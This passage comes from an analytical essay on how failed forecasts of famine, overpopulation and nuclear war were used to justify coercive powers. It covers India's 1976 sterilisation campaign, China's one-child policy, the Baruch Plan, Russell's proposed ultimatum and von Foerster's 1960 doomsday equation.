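Police also used force openly, surrounding the village of Uttawar in Haryana one night in November 1976 and taking men away for sterilisation. In Muzaffarnagar, Uttar Pradesh, they shot at crowds protesting against the campaign. Sterilisations rose from about 1.4 million in the year before the Emergency to 2.7 million in 1975–76 and more than 8 million in 1976–77, nearly double the national target. The Shah Commission, an official inquiry that the next government set up, recorded 1,774 deaths connected with the operations and 548 complaints that unmarried people had been sterilised.

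*Compulsory Sterilization in India*, an article in the American Catholic magazine Commonweal, judged the Indian proposals by conditions similar to the premises of the general argument for concentrated power. These included that voluntary methods had been tried and had failed, that the programme treated all castes and classes fairly, and that it did more good than harm. The article gave two reasons to doubt that India met the conditions. A family of only two or three children made no sense for many millions of poor Indians, and voluntary measures, including economic development, had arguably never had a fair chance. Later events supported the second reason, as India's birth rate kept falling after 1977 without another campaign on this scale, and by about 2020 Indian women were having an average of two children each.

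### Foreign lenders and the election of 1977

Foreign governments had been pressing India to lower its birth rate for a decade. During the food shortages of 1965 to 1967, President Lyndon Johnson released American wheat in small instalments and expected India to change its farm policy and do more about family planning in return. In *Population Control in India* (2006), the historian Matthew Connelly connects this use of food aid with an Indian drive to have 29 million women accept intrauterine devices. The drive seriously harmed women's health. Connelly found that foreign consultants knew about the coercion in India's programmes and often recommended it.

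The World Bank, Sweden and the United Nations' population fund were supporting Indian family planning when the Emergency began. Robert McNamara, the World Bank's president, visited in November 1976, near the height of the sterilisation campaign, and praised the government's determination. It is unclear how much the foreign money mattered, since a government this committed to sterilisation could have paid for the operations itself. Foreign approval probably mattered more, because the government had just jailed its opposition and wanted to look respectable abroad, and foreign officials were pleased with its work on birth control.

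Gandhi called an election for March 1977, apparently expecting to win. Her Congress party lost power for the first time since independence. It won no seats in Uttar Pradesh or Bihar but did well in the south, where the sterilisation campaign had been milder. Gandhi and her son both lost in their own constituencies. Opposition candidates had campaigned heavily on sterilisation, but voters had other grievances, including the arrests and slum demolitions, so the defeat cannot be attributed to sterilisation alone. The Emergency ended within days, and the number of sterilisations fell below a million the following year.

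### China's projections and the one-child policy

China's Communist Party did not need to declare an emergency, because it already held the powers that Gandhi had to declare one to obtain. The one-child policy was a clear case of concentrated oversight. China had also suffered the worst famine of the century, which killed roughly thirty million people between 1959 and 1961. Government policy caused the famine, not population growth. The government forced peasants into communes, took grain on the basis of false harvest reports, and kept exporting food while they starved.

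*Just One Child* (2008), by the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, is the best-known account of the one-child policy's origins. Its central figure is Song Jian, a missile-control expert. At a 1978 conference in Helsinki, Song came across European work that treated population as a system engineers could steer, like a rocket. This work belonged to the same movement as *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that used computer models to argue that population and industry would overshoot the earth's resources. The Cultural Revolution had nearly destroyed China's social sciences, but the country's missile programme had computers and enormous prestige.

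Song and his colleagues calculated how large China's population would be in a hundred years at different birth rates. If Chinese women kept having three children each, as they had in 1975, there would be more than 4 billion people in 2080. With 2.3 children each, there would be about 2.1 billion. If every woman had only one child from the mid-1980s, the population would peak at a little over a billion and then fall to about 370 million. Song's group thought the ideal population was 650 to 700 million.

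The birth rate was already falling fast at the time of these projections. The average number of children per woman had dropped from 5.8 in 1970 to about 2.7 in 1979, under a campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. Greenhalgh shows that other scholars proposed gentler ways to continue the fall. Liang Zhongtang, who taught at a provincial party school, wanted to allow two children, with a late first birth and a long gap before the second. In her account, the engineers' graphs made such proposals look inadequate, and several senior leaders concluded that a one-child limit was the only scientific answer. In September 1980 the party published an open letter asking its members to have only one child.

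Officials enforced the rule with fines, dismissals, compulsory insertion of intrauterine devices, and forced abortion. In 1983, the harshest year, doctors performed more than 20 million sterilisations. The same year, the United Nations gave its first Population Award jointly to Indira Gandhi and Qian Xinzhong, the minister who ran the Chinese campaign. Resistance in the countryside was so strong that in 1984 the government began letting many rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl.

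The Chinese government later credited the one-child policy with preventing 400 million births. Whyte, Wang and Cai dispute this in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015), because most of the fall in fertility came before 1980 and economic growth would probably have continued it. They add that the campaign of the 1970s was often coercive, so the early fall does not prove that persuasion alone was enough. There is better evidence that fertility can fall without coercion from the Indian state of Kerala, which the economist Amartya Sen compared with China. Between 1979 and 1991, the average number of children per woman fell from 3.0 to 1.8 in Kerala and from 2.8 to 2.0 in China. Kerala had no one-child rule, but it had high female literacy and good basic health care, which much of India lacked.

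By the early 1990s Chinese women were having too few children to replace their own generation, but the one-child policy lasted until the end of 2015. The government then raised the limit to two children, and in 2021 to three. The population has been shrinking since 2022, and the government now pays people to have children. Unlike India's campaign, which ended with an election after less than two years, China's continued for a generation after it had achieved its original purpose, and nobody outside the party had the power to stop it.

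### Cause or cover

The New Atlantis' *The Population Control Holocaust* calls Ehrlich's book the "bible" of neo-Malthusianism, the modern form of the belief that population growth will outrun the food supply. Danny Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), in *Nature*, is more measured, and holds that Ehrlich's overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies. But the chronology limits the book's responsibility. India's drive for intrauterine devices began in 1965, and Chandrasekhar proposed compulsory sterilisation before Ehrlich endorsed it. Song took his methods from European engineers. Ehrlich had more effect on opinion in the United States, and may have made it easier for American officials and donors to overlook what governments abroad were doing.

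Connelly's *Fatal Misconception* (2008) describes an international movement of foundations, demographers, aid officials and national planners who came to see population growth as a crisis too urgent to depend on ordinary consent. In his earlier article, he argues that many features of the Indian Emergency, including targets, payments and the toleration of force, took shape over the preceding decade, and that foreign and Indian advocates together made India the standard example of a world population emergency. On this view, the forecasts had helped to create a programme that was open to misuse by 1975, though they did not bring about the Emergency itself.

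Others give more weight to domestic politics. Davidson Gwatkin, who analysed the campaign soon afterwards in *Political Will and Family Planning* (1979), emphasised pressure from the top, above all from Sanjay Gandhi, the prime minister's son, and the civil service's response to it. Rebecca Williams, in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* (2014), treats the sterilisations as part of the Emergency government's own programme against poverty, and not just as Sanjay Gandhi's whim. The journalist Nicholas Kristof reviewed *Fatal Misconception* favourably and did not dispute Connelly's explanation of the Emergency. He accepted the history of forced sterilisation but argued that family planning had since reformed, and that women would suffer if readers used its past to discredit its present work.

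The timing of the Indian campaign suggests that fear of famine was not its immediate cause. The government announced its new policy just as the 1975–76 season was ending, with a record harvest of about 121 million tons. India had got through 1975, the year in the Paddocks' title, without a famine, yet the pressure to sterilise increased. By then officials were arguing from poverty rather than starvation, saying that income per person would rise faster if the population grew more slowly. Chinese leaders used much the same argument when they set income-per-person targets for the year 2000. Slower income growth is a much weaker justification for compulsion than hundreds of millions of deaths, because the harm is so much smaller. The argument is also harder to refute, because the government of a poor country can always say that the country would have been richer with fewer people.

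Karan Singh seems to have believed that population growth would keep India poor, and Song, on Greenhalgh's account, thought he was doing science, so the forecasts were not merely a pretext. But governments all over the world heard the same warnings, and most did not respond with force. Thailand brought its birth rate down from about six children per woman in the 1960s to about two in the early 1990s, mainly by making contraceptives cheap and easy to get. India in 1976 and China in 1980 both had governments that their citizens could not refuse. The forecasts gave officials a reason to want fewer births, and they gave foreign donors a reason not to ask how the numbers were achieved. But the Emergency, rather than the forecasts, explains why a teacher in Uttar Pradesh could lose his pay for missing a quota.

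In China the projections may have had a more direct effect, though this too is disputed. Liang Zhongtang, whose two-child proposal lost, later argued that the leadership had made up its mind before Song became involved. The party was already telling couples in October 1978 that one child was best and two the most they should have, well over a year before Song's projections appeared in the press. The projections therefore cannot have started the policy, but they could have helped turn a strong recommendation into a rule of one child for nearly everyone. Greenhalgh's evidence is most persuasive on this last point.

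### How the forecasters answered

Little, Brown, the Paddocks' publisher, reissued their book in 1976 as *Time of Famines*, dropping the year from the title. Later editions of Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* moved the predicted famines to the 1970s and 1980s, and the 1971 edition removed his remark that he had never met an informed person who expected India to feed itself by 1971.

Paul Ehrlich continued to defend his 1968 book, *The Population Bomb*. In 2009 he and Anne Ehrlich wrote that its most serious flaw was perhaps that it had been "much too optimistic about the future". They maintained that its scenarios had been illustrations rather than predictions, that warnings like theirs had prompted action, and that between 200 and 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. Over about forty years, that is between 5 and 7.5 million deaths a year, a continuation of existing hunger rather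 than the surge he had forecast. The book did label some of its stories about the future as scenarios, but the prologue was not labelled that way. If the warnings prompted action, the book would be a self-defeating forecast. But Ehrlich had written that the famines would come in spite of any crash programme, and India was already importing the new wheat seed in quantity in 1966, before the book was published. He also lost a bet with the economist Julian Simon about the prices of metals.

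He did not turn against compulsion either. In 2015 he told the documentary makers Retro Report that his language would be even more apocalyptic if he were writing then. He also compared letting women have as many babies as they wanted to letting people throw their garbage into a neighbour's yard, which is the same argument Hardin made about the pasture.

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, according to *In Memoriam* (2026) from Stanford's Program in Human Biology. Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* quotes a colleague who admired his "strong moral compass" and credited him with inspiring sustainability science. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* calls his warnings overstated but at least plausible at the time, and notes that older scientists such as C. P. Snow and Roger Revelle had shared his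 worry. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn't* criticizes journalists for continuing to treat him as an authority, citing his 2023 appearance on *60 Minutes*.

The dispute resumed in November, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute to Ehrlich. Demsas objected in the online magazine The Argument that it called him a visionary without explaining his vision. She wrote that it focused on his butterfly research, gave *The Population Bomb* a single paragraph, and put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. She contrasted him with Stephen Hawking, whom the journal had honoured in the same series and whose 1971 prediction about merging black holes was confirmed in 2025. Bolt's (2026) article for the conservative site Townhall, *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*, also covered the tribute, and its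 summary calls Ehrlich's legacy controversial.

Demsas's title is overstated, since Ehrlich was roughly right about how fast the population would double. Her stronger complaint is that the tribute left out his wish for the United States to help India sterilise men by force, an omission that would matter just as much if the famines he predicted had happened.

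## Atomic weapons and the proposals for a world authority

Governments in India and China used exceptional powers against a danger that did not come as forecast, but nobody ever obtained such powers to control atomic weapons. From 1945, many scientists, philosophers and officials warned that rival states with atomic bombs would sooner or later destroy one another's cities, and some wanted a single authority to control the new technology. Governments negotiated over one such proposal for more than three years and then dropped it. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945.

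### What the forecasters expected

The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1945), in *The Bomb and Civilization*, assumed that Russia and the British Empire would soon start work on atomic bombs. He expected that if both sides used them in the next war, every large city would disappear and the survivors would live in small farming communities, as in the Dark Ages. He thought the best solution was an international authority that owned all uranium, had the sole power to make bombs, and kept an army to protect both. He feared this was Utopian, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would give up the means of exterminating the other.

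Russell returned to the subject in 1946 in *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War*. Five American periodicals refused the essay before the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it, according to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 121383*, an entry in the catalogue of his letters. In *The Future of Mankind* (1950) he set a date. Before the end of the century, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would have happened:

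- the end of human life, and perhaps of all life on earth
- a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population
- the union of the world under a single government with a monopoly of all the major weapons of war

None of them had happened by 2000, or by the time UnHerd (2021) asked why Russell had been wrong.

American atomic scientists offered a similar choice in the title of *One World or None* (1946), a collection of essays that sold widely. The physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what one bomb would do to Manhattan. Albert Einstein called for a supranational organisation with sole control of military force. Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated that a determined country could build a bomb in about five years. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, slightly sooner than they had forecast.

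In a speech to American scientists in December 1960, the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow predicted that unless governments agreed to restrict nuclear weapons, China and several other states would have them within six years at most, and some of the bombs would go off within ten years. He called this a certainty. China tested a bomb in 1964, but by 1970 no nuclear weapon had exploded in war or by accident. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed in 1963 to stop testing above ground. Snow could have pointed to that treaty as the restriction he wanted, though the arms race he feared continued.

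President John F. Kennedy made a more tentative forecast in March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons. He told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that, unless efforts to stop their spread succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

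### What the authority would have owned

In January 1946 Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, headed an American committee on controlling atomic energy. The committee asked for a plan from a board of five consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the board unanimously rejected the obvious idea of banning atomic weapons and relying mainly on inspectors to enforce the ban.

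Inspection would be difficult because producing atomic energy for power stations and for bombs involves many of the same steps. An inspector would therefore have to judge what a government intended to do with a lawful plant. One uranium separation plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The work would not attract good scientists, who were the only people able to recognise a new method of production. Each government would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

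The consultants found a way round this problem in the physics of uranium. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium is useful for bombs only if one already has uranium, so whoever controlled uranium would control the bomb. The board remarked that its task would have been vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Bostrom later used a similar example, in which nuclear weapons are easy to make.

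*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. According to the report's chapter on the authority's functions (Atomic Archive), it would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and do all the mining. It would also build and run the refineries, separation plants and large reactors. Countries could run small research reactors under licence, with fuel leased from the authority and "denatured", meaning mixed with other material to make it unsuitable for bombs. The authority would do its own research on atomic explosives so that no government could get ahead of it.

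Ownership by the authority made inspection much simpler, because any government that mined uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for. The consultants did not expect the authority to defend its plants by force, and thought a United Nations guard would be "little more than a token". They proposed spreading the plants among countries instead, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others would have similar plants on theirs. In the organisation chapter, reproduced by Atomic Archive, they estimated that the government would then need at least a year to make enough bombs to affect a war. The seizure would clearly warn the other countries, which would have that time to respond.

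This was a much smaller proposal than Russell's. He wanted a government that could defeat any state in war, while the consultants wanted an authority with a monopoly on one industry and no army, which would leave as much research as possible to individual nations.

### What Baruch added

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the authority and its monopoly but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such punishment. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for violations of the atomic agreement, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), this automatic punishment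 went much further than the original recommendations.

*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, explains that Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed penalties because they thought them unworkable in the politics of the time. One of the consultants had imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" seizing a plant, and assumed that the other members would go to war with him by conventional means. Baruch thought a plan that gave only a warning offered too little security. Lilienthal agreed that the plan gave only a warning, but he and his colleagues replied that absolute security was unattainable.

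Baruch's timetable also favoured the United States, which would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. Until then, it would release its knowledge in stages. Truman had written to Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

### Why the plan failed

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and would work out controls afterwards. He rejected any change to the veto. Delegates from other countries also had doubts about the proposed change, and Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that they privately called it "unrealistic".

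On December 31, 1946, the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based largely on the American plan, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council could not agree on it and sent the matter back. By May 1948 the commission had admitted a stalemate, and in November 1949, two months after the world learned of the Soviet bomb, the General Assembly suspended the talks. OSTI's *International Control* calls the American plan a dead letter by early 1947.

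Wu identifies three main disputes, over ownership, the order of the stages, and punishment. In each, the side that went first would have taken the greater risk. If America destroyed its bombs first, the Soviet Union might not then accept controls, and if the Soviet Union first opened its territory and gave up its uranium, America might not then disarm. America was also asking for a concession it had refused to make when the United Nations was founded. It had supported the veto in 1945 because it would not let others send American forces into a war without its consent.

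Better terms might not have led to an agreement. In *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020), the historian David Holloway uses cables between Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov to show that both followed the talks closely. They added a proposal for permanent international inspection when critics pointed out that they had none. But Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American weapons either. If Gromyko was right, the authority was impossible to create because of the same distrust that made it seem necessary.

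### Russell's ultimatum

Russell's answer to that problem was that, while only America had the bomb, it and its allies could tell the Soviet Union to accept international control or face war. He had suggested in 1945 that America might impose disarmament on other countries, and that if this took one or two wars, they would be short.

Philosophers still argue over whether Bertrand Russell advocated preventive war against the Soviet Union. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes a call to attack at once, which he says Russell never made, from a call to attack if the Soviet Union refused an ultimatum. He adds that in public statements from 1945 to 1947 Russell mostly expected it to give way, and so was not recommending a policy that he thought would lead to war. In May 1948, however, Russell wrote in a private letter that he did not think the Russians would yield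 without war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, also reads the policy as a threat meant to prevent war. He contrasts it with Einstein's proposal to invite the Russians into a world government and, if they refused, to start it without them but let them join later.

The distinction matters less for judging the policy than for judging Russell's motives. He admitted in a 1959 interview that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. The harm done by a world authority therefore has to include the war that might be needed to set it up. Russell probably underestimated that harm, since America had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, too few for a quick victory over a country the size of the Soviet Union. His case also depended heavily on his forecast, since a war in 1948 could be the lesser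 evil only if a much worse one was otherwise very likely. That worse war has not happened.

Russell dropped the ultimatum after the Soviet Union had its own bomb, though his reputation for it lasted. Bone's *Two Letters Preventive War 1950–51* records that Cambridge University's Labour Club condemned his views on preventive war by 28 votes to 8 in November 1950. The 1955 *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* warned of "universal death" and urged governments to settle their conflicts peacefully. In *The Last Essay*, written in 1967, Russell still thought it practically certain that the next serious war would exterminate the human race. That forecast has no date, and years of peace cannot refute it because it is about what a war would do.

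### Deterrence and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Germany and Britain both kept large stocks of poison gas throughout the Second World War without using them on the battlefield, so there was already reason to doubt Baruch when he told the United Nations in 1946 that "the terror created by weapons has never stopped man from employing them". That year the strategist Bernard Brodie argued in *The Absolute Weapon* that if a country could strike back after an atomic attack, its enemy would have nothing to gain by attacking, and the main purpose of armed forces would be to avert wars. By the 1960s both superpowers had missiles in submarines that no first strike could reliably destroy. This kind of deterrence depends on leaders believing that the other side would retaliate, and it can work without a world authority.

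Deterrence gives other countries a reason to want bombs of their own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, was an attempt to stop them. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology, and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their plants. Almost every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did.

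| | Baruch Plan | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **Who runs enrichment plants** | The international authority | States or companies |
| **What counts as a violation** | Running such a plant without the authority | Using the material for weapons, or hiding it from inspectors |
| **Who may keep bombs** | No country, once controls are working | Five recognised states |
| **Who punishes violators** | United Nations members, with no veto | The Security Council, subject to the veto |

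The treaty therefore relies on the kind of inspection that Lilienthal's consultants had rejected, and it has failed in some of the ways they expected. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and they discovered how large it was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But no other country has joined the treaty and then built a bomb, which is a much better record than Barnard and colleagues would have predicted for a system that left dangerous plants under national control.

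### Why the war has not come

The forecasters may have misjudged how states behave. The political scientist John Mueller argues in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that leaders who remembered two world wars did not want a third, and that most governments never wanted nuclear weapons because the weapons are expensive and of little use. If he is right, self-interest was enough to prevent another world war and limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and a world government would have been a dangerous response to an exaggerated threat. The small number of nuclear states supports his claim that most governments did not want the weapons, since dozens of countries could have built a bomb and did not try. The absence of a third world war fits his claim about leaders, but it fits the other explanations just as well.

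Others credit partial controls. Sweden abandoned its weapons research in the 1960s. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes, and its promise to defend West Germany and Japan gave them less reason to start their own. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990. Kennedy's warning helped motivate some of these efforts, so his forecast may have been partly self-defeating. But these cases concern the spread of weapons, and Russell's forecast was about their use. The treaty did little to restrain the two countries most likely to fight a nuclear war, and the world's stock of warheads rose to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Deterrence, rather than inspection, would have to explain why those two countries never used nuclear weapons against each other.

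The third explanation is luck. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in the documentary *The Fog of War* (2003) that luck had prevented a nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. On 27 October that year, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force up a Soviet submarine, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow. According to one officer on board, the captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. Other accounts cast doubt on whether the captain gave that order.

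Equipment has failed too. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode. In November 1979 American warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had got into the live system. Fighter planes took off before officers established that satellites and radars had detected nothing. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflected from clouds rather than rocket exhaust.

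These incidents show that the weapons were not under perfect control. It is much harder to say how close they came to causing a war, because something also worked in each case. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors might still have waited for radar confirmation, which would never have come. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found many more accidents and false alarms than the official history had suggested, and concluded that organisations cannot make such systems completely safe.

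A long list of near misses also makes it less plausible that each was extremely close. If there had been ten, each with an even chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war would have been about one in a thousand. If each had a 10 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding it would have been about 35 percent. Even then, one such incident every ten years would mean a risk of war of about 1 percent a year.

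### What eighty quiet years can show

Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent every year. The chance of avoiding it in any one year is 0.99, and the chance of avoiding it for eighty years is 0.99 multiplied by itself eighty times, or about 0.45. A peaceful eighty years would then be almost as likely as not. The same calculation for other risks gives these results:

| Yearly risk | Chance of eighty years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next hundred years |
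|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 92 percent | 10 percent |
| 1 percent | 45 percent | 63 percent |
| 3 percent | 9 percent | 95 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.02 percent | over 99.9 percent |

The record is strong evidence against the boldest forecasts. If Snow's "certainty" meant at least a 90 percent chance of a nuclear explosion in each decade of an unrestrained arms race, the chance of eight decades without one would be at most one in a hundred million. Russell's forecast covered about fifty years. If he meant a 90 percent chance of catastrophe by 2000 without a world government, the yearly risk was about 4.5 percent, and the world had about a 3 percent chance of reaching 2026 without a catastrophe. He was probably wrong, but a reader alarmed by the near misses could still think he judged the risk correctly and the world was lucky.

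Lower risks are harder to tell apart. Someone who in 1945 thought annual risks of 0.1 percent and 1 percent equally likely should now consider the lower figure about twice as likely, because the chance of getting this far without a nuclear war was 92 percent at the lower risk and 45 percent at the higher. Even this is uncertain, partly because only people who have not been wiped out by a nuclear war can make the calculation. The risk has also varied. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. If the lower figure was right, those thirteen days were as dangerous as forty years at an annual risk of 1 percent.

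The case for a world authority depends heavily on which of the two lower figures is right. If the annual risk of nuclear war is 0.1 percent, an authority could eliminate at most a 10 percent chance of war over the next century, which might not justify a serious risk of worldwide tyranny. If the annual risk is 1 percent, it could eliminate up to a 63 percent chance, and Russell's case for an authority would still be strong, though his case for an ultimatum would not.

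## When a forecast counts as having failed

Russell's deadline of 2000 passed without a nuclear catastrophe or a world government, but he may still have judged the yearly risk correctly. What a failed forecast means for an emergency measure depends on how it failed. Suppose an engineer warns that a dam will burst, and the government uses emergency powers to clear the valley below. Months later the dam is still standing. There are five possible explanations:

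| How the forecast failed | At the dam | What follows for the evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| **It was false** | The dam was sound, and the engineer misread the gauges | It has lost its reason, and the villagers should go home |
| **Its date was wrong** | The engineer expected a burst in April, and the dam will burst in September | The villagers may still need to stay away, but the government has to produce evidence for the new date |
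| **It was a projection, and its condition lapsed** | The water would have topped the dam by Friday if the rain had continued, but the rain stopped on Wednesday | It can end, though someone should watch for more rain |
| **It gave a probability** | The engineer put the chance of a burst at 20 percent, and the dam held | The outcome cannot settle whether 20 percent was correct, so the case still depends on whether the chance is above the action threshold |
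| **People acted on it** | Workers opened the sluices and lowered the water | The sluices should stay open, but the evacuation may have contributed nothing |

The dam looks the same in all five cases, so the villagers need other evidence to tell which case they are in. One useful sign is whether the danger is growing. If Ehrlich had been wrong only about the date of the famines he predicted, hunger should have been getting worse, but the share of people who went hungry fell.

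### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They had collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does among fruit flies in a milk bottle. The Illinois group thought people were different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural hazards and grow faster.

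If a population grows at a fixed rate, it doubles at regular intervals and never becomes infinite. In the Illinois model the growth rate rises almost in proportion to the population, so each doubling takes only about half as long as the one before. The intervals shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite time, and the population becomes infinite on a definite date. Fitting this model to the 24 estimates gave

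N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until 2026.87, or the middle of November 2026. The margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way. The exact day was a joke, as Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

For 1960, τ is 66.87. Raising it to the power 0.99 gives about 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by that gives a population of about 2.8 billion. The table compares the equation's results with the World Bank's population record, from FRED's *Population, Total for World*, and with the United Nations growth rates in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

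| Year | Population on the curve | Recorded population | Yearly growth on the curve | Recorded yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5 percent | 1.6 percent |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9 percent | 1.8 percent |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7 percent | 1.8 percent |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7 percent | 1.4 percent |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9 percent | 1.3 percent |
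| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14 percent | 0.9 percent |

For more than thirty years, the world's population was larger than the equation predicted. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, notes that this was still true in 1994, halfway to doomsday. At about that time the equation's prediction overtook the actual population, and the gap then widened very fast. For the start of 2026 the equation gave more than 200 billion people, while the United Nations figure for that July is 8.3 billion. Even with the date moved 5.5 years later, to the end of its margin of error, and the other numbers unchanged, the equation gives about 25 billion people for 2025, three times the real number.

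The growth rate showed the problem much earlier. The curve requires growth to speed up every year, but real growth peaked in 1963, stayed near 2 percent until the early 1970s and then slowed. It fell below the curve's rate in about 1975, almost twenty years before the population itself fell below the curve. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) also places the visible divergence in the late 1970s. Throughout the 1980s, an official who checked only the total would have thought the equation too cautious, although it no longer described how the population grew. A government that takes powers because a danger is accelerating should therefore keep checking whether it still is.

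A close fit to centuries of data does not show that a trend will continue. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits a curve to world economic output between the years 1 and 1973. On that curve, output would have become infinite on 23 July 2005.

### A projection that readers took for a forecast

A line under the 1960 paper's title stated that the population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown". This is a projection, and its arithmetic is still correct. That November, Time reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population and was using the equation to show that accelerating growth must lead to trouble. In April 1962 he, Mora and Amiot published a reply in *Science* titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". If their 1960 equation was only a projection, a population of 8.3 billion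 does not refute it, because its condition no longer held once growth stopped accelerating.

That defence covers only part of the paper. The paper also states that "we can predict doomsday" to within about ten years, and expresses considerable confidence that technology would keep people fed for at least three more generations. These are forecasts, so readers can hardly be blamed for missing the distinction. In *Future Of The Human Race* (1961), the physicist Colin Keay told readers of a New Zealand newspaper about a forecast that there would soon be standing room only. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, called von Foerster's estimate "dead wrong".

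Official demographers often protect themselves by calling their figures projections, which leaves other people responsible for using them as forecasts. An official who uses a projection to justify an emergency power is making a forecast, and that forecast can be wrong even if the demographer made no mistake.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. They thought keeping the population constant mattered more than its size. In 1960 this would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. They mentioned legislation, heavy taxes on larger families and the loss of tax deductions as possible methods, and warned that delay would make the task harder.

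Nobody built a worldwide peoplo-stat to hold the population at a set level, and population growth began to slow within a few years. The forecast's condition stopped holding partly because people acted on a general fear of overpopulation, including through government campaigns such as China's, and partly for other reasons. In countries with shrinking populations, a true peoplo-stat would now have to press people to have more children.

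When the condition behind a projection no longer holds, the measure based on it should lapse too, and the law can ensure this by authorizing the measure only while the condition holds. If governments could have restricted births only while the world's population was growing by more than 2 percent a year, they would have lost the power in 1971 and would not have regained it since, according to United Nations figures. Such a law would also restore the power if the condition returned. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (2018) points out that groups with even slightly higher growth rates could dominate the total population within a few generations. That would be a reason to keep counting people, but not to restrict births before the trend appeared.

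### Moving the date

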